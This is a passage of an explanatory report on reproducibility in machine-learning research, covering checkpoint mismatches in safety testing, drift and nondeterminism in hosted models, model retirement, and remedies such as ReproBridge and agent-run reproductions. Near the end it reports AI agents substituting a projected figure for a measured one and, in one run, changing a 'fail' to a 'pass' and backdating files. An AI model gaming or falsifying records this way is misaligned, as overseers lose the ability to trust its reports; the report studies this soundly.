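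Neither score is comparable with current ones. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The rankings of models stayed similar but all scores rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set. That figure and o3's 10% come from two different tests, although most of the difference surely reflects better models.

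### Safety tests on an earlier checkpoint

Developers may keep training a model while testers are still checking its safety. The published results can then come from an earlier checkpoint than the one people use. A mismatch in safety results can do more harm than a disappointing mathematics score, because a company may rely on those results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The model's name is not enough to identify the version that was tested. For example, OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o1. But OpenAI gave the name o3 to two different models within four months, so a reader needs to know which checkpoint was tested before applying this result to either of them.

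Whether an earlier test still applies to the released model depends on what the test measured and what changed afterwards. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Light fine-tuning for tone or formatting is unlikely to add much of the knowledge this requires, so a test on an earlier checkpoint of the same model is still useful evidence. That evidence is weaker if the later training included relevant subjects, or if the released version has better tools or uses more computation per question. The preview of o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 from extra samples alone, and a model could gain dangerous abilities in the same way.

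It also matters whether the tested model was stronger or weaker than the released one. If testers gave an earlier checkpoint more computation than customers will get and it still couldn't complete a dangerous task, the result is fairly reassuring about a weaker product, but the same result isn't reassuring if they gave the checkpoint less computation than customers will get.

Tests of behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or misleads its users, carry over less well because late fine-tuning is often meant to change behaviour. The experimental Maverick shows how far tuning can change the way a model answers. Training a model to be more agreeable could plausibly make it refuse less often, even if nobody intended that. Developers may also use the last weeks before a release to fix problems that testers found. If the fixes worked, the published results make the released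 model look worse than it is, but someone still has to confirm that they did.

Developers can solve this by repeating the tests on the final checkpoint. If that would take too long, they can repeat a sample of them, but a small sample can miss a real change. Suppose an earlier checkpoint gave no unsafe answers to 1,000 test prompts. Its true failure rate on such prompts is then probably below 0.3%. If later training raised the rate to 2%, a check with 100 prompts would still find no failures 13% of the time. Finding no failures in 100 prompts would show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

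Choosing the best of several checkpoints can also inflate safety scores. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 500 harmful requests each, and every checkpoint has a true refusal rate of 95%. The best of the ten will score about 96.5% on average, so the developer will publish a failure rate of about 3.5% when the real one is 5%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias, just as fresh votes do on Arena.

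Outside evaluators can't tell whether their results apply to the released model unless the developer tells them which checkpoint they tested and gives them access to the final one. ARC Prize had both for o3. It tested the preview on ARC-AGI-1 in December, learned from OpenAI what had changed, and published new results about a week after the release. ARC-AGI-1 is not a safety test, but the same procedure would work for one.

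## Does a model stay the same once it is in service?

A developer can release exactly the checkpoint it tested and still change what users get a week later. Most people who study commercial models never have the weights. They send requests to an API (application programming interface), a service that runs the model on the supplier's computers and returns its answers. The answers depend on the weights and on everything the supplier puts around them, which can change in several ways while the model's name stays the same:

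- The supplier can train the model further, or point the name at a newer version.
- It can reword the system prompt.
- It can store the weights with fewer digits (quantization), which saves memory and time but slightly changes the calculations.
- It can use a faulty chat template. A template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, with markers for each speaker, and a model may do worse if the markers differ from those in its training.
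- It can route some requests to a cheaper model, or to servers with different settings.
- Its serving software can have bugs.

Eventually the supplier may retire the model, and then outsiders can't repeat the study through that service at all.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of such changes is now mostly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and four characters in June, when it skipped the steps and almost always answered that the number was not prime.

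GPT-4's programming score also fell sharply, but only because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The share of programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, but rose to 70% when the marks were removed.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that these were changes in behaviour, not losses of ability. They were responding to the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers and did not check whether the code was correct. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite", so a test containing only primes made the March version look good and the June version look terrible.

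The figures above come from a later version of the study, which tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March GPT-4 still scored 84%. However, these composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and only about one in 20 of those has no factor below 30. The March version may have identified the easy composites and guessed on the rest.

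The objection is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4 had become less capable. It matters less for reproducibility, because someone who repeated a March experiment in June with the same prompt would have got a different result either way. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes. On a set of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

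Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions side by side because OpenAI offered both under dated names. Researchers who use an undated name may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

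### Identical requests at zero temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same request should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. The rounding differences described earlier can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and on a shared server those differences depend on how many other people are using it.

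This happens because the server processes requests in batches. When a batch is large, each processor core can calculate a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split a long sum among several cores and then combine the parts. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000 + 4 + 4. A single core working from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If another core adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they can add up over the billions of such calculations a model does.

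*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers at zero temperature. An identical batch gives an identical result, but a customer can't see or control what else is in the batch. The calculations in a typical language model don't depend on the unpredictable order in which cores finish their work, although many people had blamed that order for the inconsistency.

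To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at zero temperature. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the variation came later.

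The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Taking 62% longer, as the improved version does, is acceptable for many experiments but may not be for a company with millions of customers.

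Only the server's operator can apply this fix, and a different processor or software version may still give different answers. The fix also does not remove randomness from other sources, such as whatever made Google's chip-placement agent diverge under a fixed seed.

Different wording doesn't always change the score. For example, both birthplaces in the Feynman answers are correct. The score is more likely to change on small tests, as with AIME'24 earlier, and when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

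### Faults and altered settings at Anthropic

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that "the model file never changes" and that every server ran exactly the same software. He said he could not see where drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Events in 2025 showed that an unchanged file is not enough. By then Anthropic was serving its models on three kinds of processor, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account of what went wrong that August and September:

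- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's processors corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, disrupted the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

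Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the problem with Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, so it took about a month to find and fix. Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The company denied ever reducing quality because of high demand.

According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's post, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one researcher's whole conversation could have been affected while another's was fine. The summary also says that the fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service at its peak, so two teams testing the same model on the same day could have had very different exposure to it. These accounts give the share of requests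 affected but not the loss of accuracy, so researchers who collected data that August can't correct their results.

In 2026, the quality of Claude Code fell because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits, and reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

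The third change, on 16 April, was a system-prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction after four days. In early April, two studies could both have reported testing "Opus 4.6" but tested different systems, if one used Claude Code with its default settings and the other used the API.

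### The same weights from different suppliers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't change it without researchers knowing. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so many researchers rent access from a supplier, which chooses the serving software, the numerical precision and the chat template.

The software used to serve a model can affect its test scores. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models in five serving programs on six tests. Changing the program significantly changed some scores even without random sampling, when the model always picked the most probable token. The effect varied a lot from one model to another and was larger on factual tests than on tests of social bias.

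Rankings seem to be more stable than scores. In the study cited earlier, which compared reference software with Ollama, Pape and colleagues found that the models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and test. But the models' scores were often far apart, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking of two similar models would hold.

*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that all offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. In its table, their accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems ranges from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the caption gives 12.5. The paper attributes the gap to faster versions that use 8-bit numbers. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 9.5-point gap is about three problems, and some of it may be chance. The fastest service produced tokens 12 times as quickly as the slowest.

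These differences may not show up in the price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that most suppliers' prices for popular models are within 5% of the official price, but their speed and the maximum length of text they accept vary much more.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, compares suppliers itself. It noticed that differences between suppliers were affecting the scores of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Its test focuses on tool calls, the model's structured requests to run a program such as a web search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a supplier and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

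In results dated 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls for Kimi K2 Thinking on the company's standard service, 1,984 on its faster service and 1,703 on the supplier Fireworks. All the calls were correctly formatted, so a format check would have found no problem, but Fireworks' version made 13% fewer calls than the standard service. Moonshot ran the test at temperature 1, so the counts would vary somewhat between runs, but its own two services differed by only about 1%.

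Moonshot AI also looks for faults by having the model write long answers to mathematics problems. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, these answers reveal damage from quantization and errors in how the server stores earlier parts of the text, both of which short tests can miss.

Files that come with the weights can also be at fault. The vLLM article *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a popular serving program, and traces failed tool calls to Kimi K2's chat templates. It recommends copies of the model with templates updated after a particular revision. Two people with identical weights could therefore get different tool calls because one downloaded the model earlier.

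### Testing which model a service runs

A researcher can check a supplier by comparing its answers with answers from the published weights. The difficulty is that a model at normal temperature rarely writes the same thing twice, so the test has to compare two distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collecting on average ten answers per prompt from each.
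2. Count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character.
3. Calculate a distance: the average match between two reference answers, plus the average match between two answers from the service, minus twice the average match between one of each.
4. Find out how large this distance would be by chance if both sets came from the reference copy.

Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 12% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14%, and an answer from the reference model matches one from the service at 10%. The distance is 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.06. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

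In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine suppliers, each service offering one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven services from five suppliers failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The researchers set the test so that a faithful service would fail at most 1% of the time, so chance alone should have produced less than one failure among the 31.

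Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. But a failed test doesn't show the cause, which might be quantization, a hidden watermark or a temperature setting that the service ignored. It also doesn't mean the answers were worse. On programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy.

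A service that passes the test may still be running an altered model. In simulations with known alterations, such as quantization and watermarks, the test typically caught 77% of cases, and it was less sensitive in the real audit because the services returned text rather than tokens. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the suppliers that passed. The paper discloses this and says that no supplier saw the results before publication.

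These results also go out of date. Groq's Llama 3.1 8B failed on programming prompts in 2024. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five suppliers of that model at zero temperature and found Groq's version close to what the company advertised. The two methods differ, so this doesn't prove that Groq changed anything. *DiFR* also warns that a high score can result from a harmless difference, such as a different chat template.

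Undisclosed substitution is a greater risk with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to official models. It uses Gao and colleagues' test and a fingerprinting method that tries to identify a model from its answers. The models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers statistically different from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions, and the fingerprinting also suggested that they were not the official models. A study that used this reseller may have attributed another model's results to GPT-5.

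### Papers that outlast their models

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to list every model in 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026:

| | Papers | Share of the 20,575 |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one deprecated model | 14,723 | 71.6% |
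| Used at least one model that had been shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Had no closed model from the three companies left to rerun | 1,348 | 6.6% |

In the first row, "deprecated" means that OpenAI has announced a model's retirement, but the model still works until its shutdown date. The third row is the best count of papers whose closed-model experiments could not be rerun at all. That count has probably grown since, because GPT-4, which appears in 6,513 of the papers, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

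Dong and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because many papers give only a product name, such as "ChatGPT", which the researchers could not match to a version. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Other errors may have raised the figures. Where a paper named only a model family, the researchers used the family's official retirement date, although a particular version might have had a different one.

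Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers (*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*). In 41.6% of them, the supplier had retired the model or planned to retire it within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model was already unavailable when the paper came out. These include a third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Peer reviewers of some of those papers could not have tried the model.

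A model's retirement is rarely the only obstacle to reproducing a result. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat software-engineering studies that used commercial models. Only five of 69 studies were fit to attempt. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three. They found withdrawn models in at least four studies, as well as missing instructions and code that would not run.

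Hosted open models can also go out of service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight models in its main comparison did so on 15 July 2026, a month after the measurements. A reviewer could still download the weights of one of them, Google's Gemma 3 12B, and run it, but not with the same serving software and settings. The researchers could check much of their analysis only because they had saved 293 raw outputs, but they can't use these to learn how the models would have answered a new prompt.

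### What a dated version guarantees

A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 is meant to always refer to the same version of a model. It protects a study from deliberate updates and tells readers which version the researchers used. However, the serving software, the hardware and the batch size can still change, and so can the system prompt and default settings of a product like Claude Code. The 2025 faults at Anthropic were in the servers, so a dated name would not have prevented them.

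Using a dated version name also doesn't keep the model available. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would still work after its dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. Switching to an undated name may keep a program running, but it can also change the model a study is testing without any error message.

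Requests to Anthropic's retired models return an error, so the failure is at least visible. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper. An earlier version of the policy, from 2025, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed availability for at least a year after launch. Access can also stop for reasons other than retirement. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily suspended Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

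Cloud companies that run Claude themselves may set different retirement dates, so researchers can sometimes still use a model there after Anthropic retires it, though on different servers. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software support ends, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its public models and may offer old ones again. Unless it does, only Anthropic can rerun experiments on a retired model that no other supplier offers.

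## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

The other remedies, like dated version names, only partly fix these mismatches. Conferences ask authors to disclose more, researchers package their code more carefully, AI agents rerun experiments, and outsiders test finished systems.

### Checklists and code policies

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors submitting a paper answer questions about whether it contains the details others would need. That year the conference also ran a challenge in which outsiders tried to reproduce accepted papers. It covered only 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues.

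A checklist takes authors little effort, but it works only if they notice the problem. If Google's chip-placement researchers had been asked on a checklist whether their paper gave the weights of its cost function, they could truthfully have answered yes, because the paper gives 0.01 for both. The code, which has different defaults, came out seven months later.

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Documentation began to improve before conferences introduced checklists, so a general movement towards open science may explain more of the change than the checklists do.

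Clear writing may matter more than any reproducibility form. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He reproduced 63.5% of them, counting a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. Readability, including clear details and informative pseudocode, best predicted success. When the original authors helped, the success rate was 85%, although authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers.

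Most of the main conferences encourage authors to share code but don't require it. NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV let reviewers ignore submitted code. ICML says it considers whether code is available when making decisions, but reviewers may choose not to open the supplementary files. Some conferences in neighbouring fields are stricter. VLDB, a database conference, requires code. ASIACCS, a computer security conference, requires it unless authors have a good reason not to share it, but in 2026 it had no process for evaluating the code.

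Reviewers seldom use the code they get. Hicsonmez and colleagues oversaw 74 submissions to recent computer-vision conferences, and 16 came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, and both simply praised the authors for sharing it.

To measure how often authors release code, the researchers had a language model search for working repositories for papers at five conferences. They report a marked decline in 2025 at all five, but percentages calculated from their tables show a less uniform picture:

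| Conference | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% |
| ICCV (2023 and 2025) | 47.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| ICML | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% |

The share of papers with any code rose slightly at ICML and hardly changed at ICLR. The share with training code fell at all five conferences, by about 11 percentage points at ICCV and NeurIPS. Outsiders usually need the training code to check a cost function.

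*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found code for 77% of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers, much more than the 49.3% in the table. It also searched the supplementary files, where some authors put their code. But it started with 1,000 papers and left out 313 that its software could not fully verify. If none of those had code, the share would be 53%, close to the table's figure.

### Artifact review and badges

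In artifact review, a committee gets the authors' code and data, tries to run them and awards a badge if they work. The pattern-recognition conference ICPR has offered a badge since 2016. It considers only already accepted papers for the badge, so a failure can't keep a paper out. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* awards badges for sharing code or data and for independent reproductions. It also publishes reports by people who reimplement papers from earlier issues.

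A reviewer who compared Circuit Training's settings with the *Nature* paper would have found the different weights in minutes. The use of starting positions would have taken longer to find, but it is in the clustering code. Rerunning the experiment would have been harder, because one training run on a large design takes days and costs about $2,100 in computing, which few volunteer reviewers could pay. Artifact review is therefore best at finding conflicts that are visible in the code and at checking results that take little time or money to recompute.

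### Packaging the whole experiment

Authors can also make the experimental system easier to copy. They can share the program in a container, a file that also holds the libraries and system files the program needs. They can name the commit, a saved state of the code repository with its own identifier, so that readers know exactly which version of the code ran. They can also share the settings file, which records the options, and the log, which records what happened during the run.

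With packaging, the San Diego team's simulated annealing program gave identical layouts on different processors, even though a run can take 11 hours on an Intel processor and three on a faster AMD one. At nine points in each run, the program copies the eight best layouts from its 80 parallel searches over all the others, so one rounding difference could change which layouts it copies and soon affect every search. The container keeps the software the same but not the processor, which is presumably why Cheng and colleagues also needed the stored table of exponentials.

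This was fairly easy because the team had written the program and it runs on ordinary processors. The same methods would not stop Circuit Training's runs from diverging under a fixed seed.

Naming the commit tested is easier and prevents a common confusion between versions of the code. The two San Diego studies tested versions of Google's code about two and a half years apart, and Cheng and colleagues give the commit for each. Baseline versions need to be named too. The *Nature* paper compared Google's method with a version of the placer RePlAce that its developers had deprecated by January 2021, while the second San Diego study used a version from August 2024.

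Logs help outsiders even when they can't copy the original hardware. Google published a training log for Ariane that showed about 2.3 steps per second. The San Diego team's computers ran at 0.9, so the team knew to allow about 2.6 times as long for training. That log is no longer online, which is a good reason to archive logs with the paper.

Packaging preserves mistakes along with everything else. A container with the hypothetical image classifier would give everyone the same 90% result without revealing the hidden averaging.

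### ReproBridge: a guide to go with the code

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, try to add the missing explanation. Someone who reproduces a result usually has to repair the code, guess at settings and work out how the program's output becomes a number in a table. That knowledge is often lost afterwards. In ReproBridge, AI agents do this work once and leave a package for the next person. They build it in three stages:

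1. Before running anything, the agents write down what each result should measure: the data, model, procedure and statistic, with the source of each detail and any open questions.
2. They build a working software environment, run the experiments and record every repair and failure.
3. They assemble the package and test it from a clean start.

A separate agent reviews the plan, the runs and the finished package. When the paper and the code conflict, the agents follow the paper and record the conflict.

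The package contains repaired code, environment setup instructions, a launcher for each experiment and a written guide. For each ambiguity, the guide gives its location, what is missing, what the agents chose and why, how much the choice might matter and which results it affects. The guide also separates repairs that make the code run from corrections to what the code calculates.

One paper, for example, did not explain how to combine several distances between formulas into a single score. An agent working from the released code added up four distances and reported 60. The guide specifies the average, and an agent with the package reported 15.

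To test the packages, Wang and colleagues chose 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers with public code. Five people separately ran each experiment, with help from coding agents, to measure how much its results normally vary. A new result passed if it was within about three standard deviations of the five results' average, or within 1% of that average if that range was wider. For example, if the five results averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, anything from about 78.5 to 81.5 would pass.

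Agents with no memory of the earlier work then tried to reproduce 1,029 results, using either the released code or the package. An attempt succeeded only if its result fell within the range and passed an audit by another AI system, which checked for copied or invented numbers.

| Model | Success with released code | Success with package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
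| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

Some of the gain might come from having any earlier work to build on, even if it is untidy. To check, the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the code, scripts and logs left over from another agent's attempt at 12 of the papers. It succeeded on 81.2% of the results, compared with 73.9% using the released code and 93.0% using the full package. Removing any one of the package's four parts lowered success by 3 to 5 percentage points. These comparisons come from a single evaluation, but they suggest that organising and explaining the work helps a good deal.

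The size of the gain depends partly on the auditor. In the first of three evaluations, the average gain was about 16 points with Codex, the main auditor, and 13 with Claude. Codex also caught more cases where an agent substituted another figure for the one it measured. For example, one agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a figure projected from a partial run. Most of these substitutions happened with the released code.

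Wang and colleagues started with 1,463 results and measured the 92.6% success rate only on those for which the five people's runs agreed with the published number. If the agents had failed on all the excluded results, their success rate with the packages would have been about 65%. The packages also lowered success on three to six of the papers, depending on the model. Nobody has yet tested whether the packages help human readers.

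Building a package cost about $140 per paper in AI fees. Agents that use the packages cost less to run, and with the Claude models the savings would cover the cost after 8 to 13 rounds of reproducing all 36 papers. Gemini is cheaper to run, so the savings are smaller and it would take about 76 rounds. Few papers are reproduced that often. A better reason to use ReproBridge, which its developers give, is that authors could run it before they submit a paper and fix the problems it finds.

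Comparing papers with their code does seem to reveal discrepancies. In a separate analysis, agents read the papers and code and recorded 238 contradictions, not counting details missing from either the paper or the code. One paper gives a learning rate ten times smaller than the one in its code. In another, the code squares a distance that the paper leaves unsquared, which changes the training objective.

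The 238 findings average more than six per paper, similar to what Baumgärtner and Gurevych found in 20 papers. People confirmed those earlier findings, but nobody has systematically checked these 238, and agents also decided which 73 were severe. Wang and colleagues did not correct the contradictions one at a time and rerun the experiments, so the findings show where to look for errors but not how many published numbers are wrong.

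### AI agents that rerun or rebuild papers

Agents are already very good at rerunning code that works. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code and data and answers questions by running them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test. The earlier version had 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Results also depended on the tools around the model. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with one set of tools and 51.3% with another.

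CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results someone has already reproduced. To see whether agents help with ordinary papers, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised trial. Five evaluators attempted 20 papers, each working on five with an agent and five without. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and the true difference may be larger because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit. However, the evaluators were also among the study's authors, and they measured speed, not whether the reproductions were correct.

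PaperBench is harder because agents must rebuild 20 papers without the authors' code. The best agent in the original 2025 test scored 21%, while people with doctoral-level training scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, according to Scale AI. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2026 scores are not comparable with the 2025 ones because they come from a lighter version of the test, which grades an agent's code but not its results. The models have surely improved a lot, but writing plausible code is easier than reproducing the published results.

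Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether agents can get that number. Their benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with one result to reproduce from each, and agents could use whatever the authors had released. The best agent for each group reproduced:

- 41% of the results when code, data and weights were public
- 27% when the weights were missing, so the agent had to train the model
- 15% when the code was missing, so the agent had to write it

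Current success rates are probably higher, because the study did not include the strongest public models. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped early. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

The drop from 41% to 15% suggests that releasing code and weights is worth the effort. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the three groups contain different papers, and methods released without code may be harder to reproduce anyway.

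An agent's failure to reproduce a paper's results is weak evidence against the paper. If agents fail on 85% of papers without code, one more failure barely changes how likely it is that the paper is wrong. A success is more informative, provided someone checks that the agent ran the experiment.

The largest trial so far of using coding agents to reproduce papers showed that the approach can cover many papers but is unreliable. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event in the summer of 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. They judged 266 papers fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

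Scale was one difficulty, because a claim can hold at full size and fail in a small test. Some of the disputed claims may therefore be true. Hugging Face, the event's host, allowed a toy version of an experiment only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and entrants had to label it as such. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claim an entrant said was false.

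Reproduction also earns researchers more credit than it used to. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the ML Reproducibility Challenge, the source of many of SciCoQA's cases, is now an official part of the conference. Its committee selects from papers that the journal TMLR has already accepted. Studies are eligible whether or not they confirm the original result, and the topics include automated replication tools.

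### Verifying what can't be reproduced

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue in their September 2026 position paper that conferences should ask for less than full reproducibility and actually check what they ask for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reproducing a result requires code, data and weights, and conferences are not ready to make authors release them.
2. Released code does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced, and reviewers don't have time to check it properly.
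3. If only the authors can run an experiment, nobody else can catch their errors.
4. Authors already have records that others could check: logs of the experiment, and the model's saved answers with the script that scores them. These rarely contain anything secret.
5. Conferences should therefore require these records, have reviewers check them and publish a rating with each accepted paper.

The code-sharing figures support the first premise, although VLDB shows that a conference can require code. The second premise is true of human reviewers today but may not stay true, because agents that can rerun working code make checking less work. The researchers themselves expect automated reports on whether a paper matches its code.

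The third premise is hard to dispute. The fourth is mostly right for universities, but the proposed logs include the model's size and an estimate of the computing it needed, which some companies keep secret. Authors could ask for an exemption, and the most secretive companies would probably ask most often.

The proposal would take little enough of reviewers' time to be worth trying. In a test with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring script took about five minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. The proposal would also address a serious problem, since changing only the scoring rule moved one model's mathematics score by about 36 points in Verma's experiment.

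Authors could forge the records, and Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes this easy. They argue that a forged log is clear evidence of misconduct, whereas an author can explain away an unreproducible result as an oversight. In one ReproBridge run, the scores were genuine, but the AI agent had changed a "fail" to a "pass" in the accompanying records and backdated some files.

The best objection is that accurate records confirm the reported number but not the paper's explanation of it. A reviewer of the invented image classifier would recalculate 90% from the saved predictions and rate the paper as consistent, although the paper leaves out the averaging. A reviewer would probably also miss most of the techniques that the PPO paper leaves out. Readers might then trust a misleading description more than before.

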